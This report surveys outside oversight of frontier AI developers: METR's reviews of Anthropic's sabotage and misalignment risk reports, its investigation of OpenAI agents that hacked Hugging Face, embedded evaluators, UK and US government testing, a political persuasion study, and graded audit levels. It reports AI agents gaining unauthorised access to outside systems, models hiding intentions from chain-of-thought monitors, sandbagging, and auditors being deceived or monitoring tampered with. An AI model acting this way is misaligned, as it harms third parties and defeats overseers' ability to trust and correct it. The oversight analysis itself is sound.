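The terms varied widely across four other engagements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a safety argument that Anthropic had written about two of its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment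 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The longest of the four led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

| | Anthropic pilot report, October 2025 | OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Anthropic risk report, 20 October 2026 | Assessment inside Anthropic, 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
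| Staff | A small team | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Three authors | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Duration | Ten weeks from first draft to publication | Six days on site, in three visits | "Relatively lightweight", in METR's words | Eleven weeks |
| Access | Unredacted report, other internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | About 1,300 transcripts, agents' messages, answers from staff | The internal risk report only | Internal data on model performance, computing, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews |
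| Payment | Not stated | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | METR's standard policy is to take none | None, but free model use |
| Scope | Whether two models posed a very low risk of sabotage | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | Whether the risk from misaligned models was low | How fast Anthropic's models were improving, and why |
| Redaction of METR's text | Anthropic checked for confidential material and changed nothing | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Anthropic could remove any part and removed nothing | Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence |
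| Veto | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, on the informal understanding that it would not judge the conclusions | None stated | Yes, but Anthropic did not use it | None stated; METR freely shared its main conclusions |

A company's right to redact anything non-public can come close to a veto over an evaluator's report, because most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. As a protection, METR may disclose that a company has redacted its text and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material.

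### Checking a written argument

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model secretly doing poor work on safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. For each main claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether the claim was right. METR called a problem "critical" only if it would probably change the report's main conclusion.

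METR first asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. For example, Anthropic had to say whether training had silently reduced a dangerous ability, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests, and whether the company had withheld anything essential. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview can't rule out much.

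The written questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its written reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company can give a wrong answer in good faith, and an auditor can uncover the mistake by asking a follow-up question, without access to the model's weights.

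Anthropic also fixed many of the problems METR raised about its drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of which are new. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by habit, without writing any reasoning about them, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. It could not verify some of the information behind this judgement, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer model.

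Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR found them small and justified, and persuaded Anthropic to summarise one removed passage that was important to the argument. Readers can't see the missing text, so it helps them to learn from someone who has seen it whether it would change the conclusion.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, because it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. Readers can compare the two to see how the review changed after Anthropic responded.

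### A critical review that Anthropic could have blocked

Jurkovic and colleagues had much less access in October 2026, when they saw only Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

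Even in this brief review, access to the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments, so the right to veto did not prevent criticism here. However, published reviews are a poor guide to how often companies use a veto, because readers may never hear about blocked reviews. Reviewers may also soften their work in advance if they know a company can block it.

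The reviewers' main reason for calling the risk low will weaken as the models improve. Inside Anthropic, METR assessed how quickly that is happening.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and said a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them.

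Bot Mutiny sets out how METR reached its estimate. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
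| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR considered its guess substantially uncertain, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

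News reports simplified these findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because a model that improves quickly at tasks with clear answers may improve more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge.

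Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what the August report said about AI automating research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's report conveyed much less doubt than the private version about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was consistent with the central estimate in the private version, which was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it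 seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR worked inside Anthropic but lacked unrestricted access to its internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic was therefore still partly in charge by Bogen's test of who decides what an assessor may examine.

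### What a reader can still check

Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors. For the same reason, redaction is likely to be heaviest where an assessment deals with a company's technical lead.

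Readers can't see several key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements from better methods rather than more computing power), or details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR lists the kinds of missing evidence in a table.

Readers can still compare the published numbers with the conclusion. METR's main estimate of 1.9 supports "about twice as fast", but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 also allows for almost no acceleration. METR's own range of roughly 1.3 to 3 is similar, so a reader who saw only the published numbers would be about as uncertain about the speed as METR was. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check, because the published test scores show how fast the models improved but not why.

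METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because another evaluator could look at the same evidence and reach a different conclusion. Until another evaluator reviews it, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, which METR itself says is not ideal.

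### Six evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October 2026, two months after this assessment had begun. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Such embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic presented the change as a way to be accountable for safety decisions without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. It had also just signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

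Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use Anthropic's internal tools and see roughly as much as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them.

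According to the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. They can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic can still remove the evidence for it. The new terms let Anthropic redact less than it could in the November assessment, when it could redact any non-public information. How much less depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the redaction categories, and no outside arbitrator checks its decisions under the terms that EconoTimes describes.

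Preparing for an outside review can expose a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. METR had not yet begun to analyse that set, but its request led Anthropic to run a much more thorough search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

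Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' behaviour. METR had just published its own account of what such an investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main requirements:

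- The investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- They have complete transcripts, or the environments they need to reconstruct the incident.
- They can interview staff.
- They can search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

METR would also like investigators to test what happens when a developer leaves out parts of the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

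The work at OpenAI was much more limited. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived on 29 July for a two-day visit and later returned twice, spending six days on site in total. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and its staff answered questions. But the investigators could not query the main model, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again.

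The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. They could not investigate earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, or what it planned to fix.

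The investigators could describe what the agents did and how they reasoned, but these limits kept them from answering two of the most important questions on METR's own list: whether particular training had caused the behaviour, and whether the company's planned changes would address the cause.

Time was also short. Three people working only on the transcripts for eight hours a day over six days would have had less than seven minutes for each one. The transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

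OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators found gaps. On the second visit, they ran more experiments and clarified how OpenAI had put together its datasets. After they noted in a second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The freedom to ask for more is valuable because investigators who depend on a company for records can't always tell what has been left out.

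OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

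OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their report doesn't confirm OpenAI's account.

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. Unlike an NTSB investigator, METR needed the company's invitation, and it could not have investigated if it had rejected OpenAI's terms.

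### How independent is METR?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges believes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. During the assessment at Anthropic, one METR team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR says its policy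 is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest, which helps readers decide how much to trust a finding but doesn't remove the conflicts it discloses.

Eleven weeks of work by 2.5 people amounts to about half a year of one person's time. That may be enough to analyse one question about the speed of research. Amodei's much more ambitious proposal asked embedded evaluators to verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Six people might manage part of this, but they would have to choose carefully what to examine.

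METR lacks the authority of bank supervisors, who work for the state, have a legal right to inspect, and can order a bank to change its practices. METR entered Anthropic by invitation and can only recommend changes. The October announcement widened METR's access but gave it no legal right to stay. SE Gyges's criticism appeared a month before that announcement but still applies on this point.

METR depends less on the companies for money. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. The roughly $400,000 of free model use at OpenAI was less than 1% of that sum. METR therefore avoids the worst feature of the old system in Gujarat, where each factory paid its own auditor. But the companies still choose METR and could stop inviting it.

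METR is unusually candid about this pressure, and acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. In its report on the OpenAI incident, METR says the investigators knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. Readers can't tell which passages were affected. But the critical review of 20 October shows that METR can publish an unwelcome judgement while its staff are working inside the company.

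Confidentiality rules also limit what METR's staff can say elsewhere. METR tells them to base comments about AI developers on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about developers except in official communications. These rules help prevent leaks, and companies would be unlikely to share much without them. They also mean the public will mostly hear about problems inside a company through reports the company can redact.

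In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as "informal pilots" and said it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Its later reviews are closer to audits because they compare a company's written claims with evidence and report a conclusion. The assessment of Anthropic's speed combines measurement with expert judgement, while the work at OpenAI was a limited incident investigation.

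On the day Anthropic announced its new terms, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a TechCrunch event that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they examine, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Solaiman has an interest in the subject because Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

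By her criteria, METR's assessment of Anthropic is only partly repeatable. Another team with the same test scores could redo the calculation, and METR has shown how much the answer depends on the method. The interviews and the hidden evidence are harder to reproduce. Anthropic could let a second organisation examine the same material before seeing METR's conclusions. If the two reached similar estimates, readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion they couldn't check themselves.

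## Government institutes as testers

The government institutes that test AI models before release have mostly had to ask companies for access, as does METR, which has no legal right to it. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

### How the institutes test a model

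The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. Developers decide case by case what each outside party may see, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Developers can also keep a test short, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

CAISI works under written agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

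The public sees only part of the results. In Britain, findings go to the companies, national security bodies and foreign counterparts, according to a UK government factsheet. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but it did not name the models in its announcement.

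The British institute has published results from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. The institute also tests whether safeguards can be bypassed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That chatbot was probably GPT-5.5. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that it shares such findings with the companies, which "try to fix it" and report back. To show that a fix had worked, the institute would have to repeat the attack on the changed system and publish the result.

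### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents in one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests interfered with a real software project. The institute admitted that its "evaluation design choices" had partly enabled this, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

To learn the most that a model can do, testers may have to give it an attacker's tools and switch off its filters, but it can also do the most damage under those conditions. Private testers have had the same problem. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which a wrong setting let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in another organisation's service.

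Testers therefore owe a duty of care to people who never agreed to take part. Before a test, they should ask what the model could reach if it ignored its instructions, and cut off any access the test doesn't need. During the test, someone must be able to monitor the model and stop it. If it still causes harm, testers should tell the people affected and deal with the cause before resuming similar tests.

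After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and published an account of what had happened. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then tightened limits on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. These precautions may make some tests less realistic, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to risk harming strangers.

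### A study of political persuasion

Research on human subjects already has rules of this kind, including ethics review and informed consent. The British institute followed them in its largest published study of a social impact, which it conducted with researchers from four universities. That study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how far chatbots can change political opinions.

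They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue, talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position, and then rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models (17 by the count in the paper's discussion). Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

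In a typical condition, the chatbot moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a lot, and someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees, so this doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

The researchers then compared possible sources of persuasive power:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message written by it | 3.60 |
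| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Personal information had surprisingly little effect, given how many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. The result for the reply-picking program matters more to people who test models before release. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the program chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A government that examined only the largest new models would miss persuasive systems built from small ones.

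### Persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

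The most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that a chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

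False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of saying so much.

### What a survey cannot show about elections

The participants were paid. They could leave after two exchanges and most carried on, which suggests they were interested, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose a long political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life. The experiments also had no opposing campaign. In an election, the same voter might hear from chatbots on both sides, along with friends, newspapers and candidates. The researchers also measured agreement with policy statements rather than how people voted.

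The effect also fades, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month. Suppose that one voter in 50 has a conversation that moves them by 10 points. The average shift across all voters is then 0.2 points, which falls to 0.08 after a month if 40% of it lasts. This could still matter in a close contest if a campaign reached the right people, but the experiment doesn't show whether one would.

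Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI might come to outdo even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that it does, at least in text conversations. This makes it more urgent to find out how many people will have such conversations.

The study differs from the institute's pre-release tests in several ways. The closed models were already available to customers, so the researchers needed no early access. They registered their plans in advance and published their code. They set no limit on how persuasive a chatbot may be, so no company passed or failed.

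### The American framework

The United States has gone furthest in giving the state a role before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", regardless of other abilities such as persuasion.

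The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's, although people often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order gives NIST a consultative role and doesn't mention CAISI. Under its terms, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

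Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only on 9 June. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government acted because of a technique for bypassing the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the problem was addressed, and Anthropic restored the model the next day.

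### GPT-5.6, from preview to release

OpenAI's handling of its next model is the clearest public example of a developer changing its plans after a government review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the case and quotes the company's statements.

1. OpenAI showed the government its release plans and what the model could do.
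2. The government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.
3. On 26 June OpenAI did so, and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned to open access to everyone.
4. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The review delayed public access by at least 12 days. In its statement, OpenAI said that the government made the request, but it didn't explain why or specify whether officials had tested the model themselves or only heard about its capabilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

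### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article published by Lawfare in October. He set out his reasoning in the think tank's article on GPT-5.6. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the government set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after a competitor lost its product, when refusing would have meant risking the same treatment.

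Some conservatives agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as having created an involuntary preapproval regime.

The argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, but less convincing about whether a settled system exists. It rests on two cases within a month, and in one of them the government had a specific security reason. A real licensing law would also tell companies what they had to do to get a licence, but the rules here are secret, which makes the system hard to describe and arguably worse for companies than such a law.

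Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

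The framework is seven pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government withheld it under three exemptions from the freedom of information law, which cover classified material, information that other laws protect, and privileged communications within government. The last exemption is an awkward fit for a document that officials were supposed to design with private companies.

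### Should the state be the tester?

A government tester has two advantages. It can use classified information that no company or nonprofit could lawfully obtain, such as which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting. And taxpayers fund it, so unlike the auditors of the Gujarati factories, it isn't paid by the companies it tests. But it has interests of its own. NIST says that CAISI's agreements also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and a government that wants its own companies to win that competition has a reason to go easy on them.

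Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. Some secrecy is justified because a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But this doesn't justify hiding the rules. A writer for Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the threshold of computing power or capability that triggers a review. A developer would then know whether the rules applied to its model, and a member of Congress could ask whether officials had followed them.

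Political direction is harder to guard against. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that the government restricted Anthropic's models because of a feud over the military use of Claude, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the order as part of a wider pattern of broad executive discretion. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly names his own party, but not the opposition, a "trusted partner" before an election. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But because the reasons for such decisions are not public, even a well-founded one can look like revenge. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

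The third objection is that voluntary testing fails when it is most needed. Another writer for Just Security says it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Defenders can reply that cooperation has produced dozens of evaluations without a new law, and that companies may share more with a tester they trust than with one that can punish them. Those are good reasons to continue cooperating, but they don't answer the objection, because a company can still refuse to be tested.

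Britain may already have reached that point. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Three days later, the institute published results from simulations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it was not shut out entirely. Conner says it is an open question whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute needs permission from the US government as well as from the companies.

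Open models are not subject to this kind of review. The American framework leaves them out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The AI Security Institute has found that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Thirty days of early access can still give defenders time to repair software, but within months anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities. Governments can at least test open models without the developer's permission once they are released.

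In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named the lack of legal powers to obtain models as one of ten gaps in the country's rules. The AI Security Institute has been more cautious. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements and will work with developers on good practice that might later become formal standards. A legal right of access would prevent companies from refusing a test, but Parliament would still have to decide whether the institute could publish a result that a company or a minister wanted to keep quiet.

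## A proposal for graded audits, and the standards that exist today

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations and have governments oversee them. They argue that governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models, and that making the state the main auditor would concentrate too much power over AI in one institution. Many of the co-authors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI or, in the case of the AI Underwriting Company, use audits in insurance. Brundage and colleagues note that they don't all endorse every claim in the paper.

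### Four levels of assurance

The proposal's main tool is a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months | Several years | Continuous |
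| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Everything the company does | Everything, including possible attempts to deceive the auditor |
| Access to models | Several versions, through an interface, with the option of switching filters off | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, removal of any safeguard | White-box access to all models, and the training data | The same, with records that nobody can secretly alter |
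| Access to the company | Written statements and interviews with key staff | Safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Any document, process or relevant employee | Several separate audit teams and inspections at short notice |
| What it can miss | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Completely new ways of cheating |
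| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. If investment in AAL-3 and AAL-4 began soon, they thought AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's later assessment inside Anthropic was roughly as long as an AAL-2 audit and included the interviews such an audit would, but it did not test whether safeguards worked.

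### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that "our safeguards block most requests for help with fraud". The details that follow are invented.

At AAL-1, the auditor sends the company's chatbot 1,000 requests for things like fake invoices and phishing emails, and the safeguards block 910. The auditor can conclude that this version blocked 91% of these requests during three weeks of testing, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The auditor has to rely on the company's statement that customers get the same version.

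At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the release records and checks statistically that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor might find that the company ran five tests and published only the most flattering result. An auditor who finds no such problems can conclude that the company's figure is accurate and that the company followed its own release checks for the products in the sample.

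An AAL-3 auditor monitors every product for years and would notice if engineers relaxed the filter for one group of customers. The auditor could therefore conclude that the safeguards had blocked at least 90% of test requests on all the company's products since March. This conclusion would lapse automatically if the company made a major change.

At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company may be cheating, for example by secretly selling an unfiltered version. They compare the computing work its chips have done with the work it has declared, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then rule out any significant hidden service, even one the company had tried hard to conceal.

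The scale is designed to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. The fraud claim could go wrong in this way for several reasons:

- The main chatbot has good filters, but a cheaper model from the same company doesn't.
- The company loosens the filter a week after the audit.
- Fraudsters divide a request into harmless-looking pieces and send them from different accounts.
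- Thieves steal the model's weights and run it without any filter.

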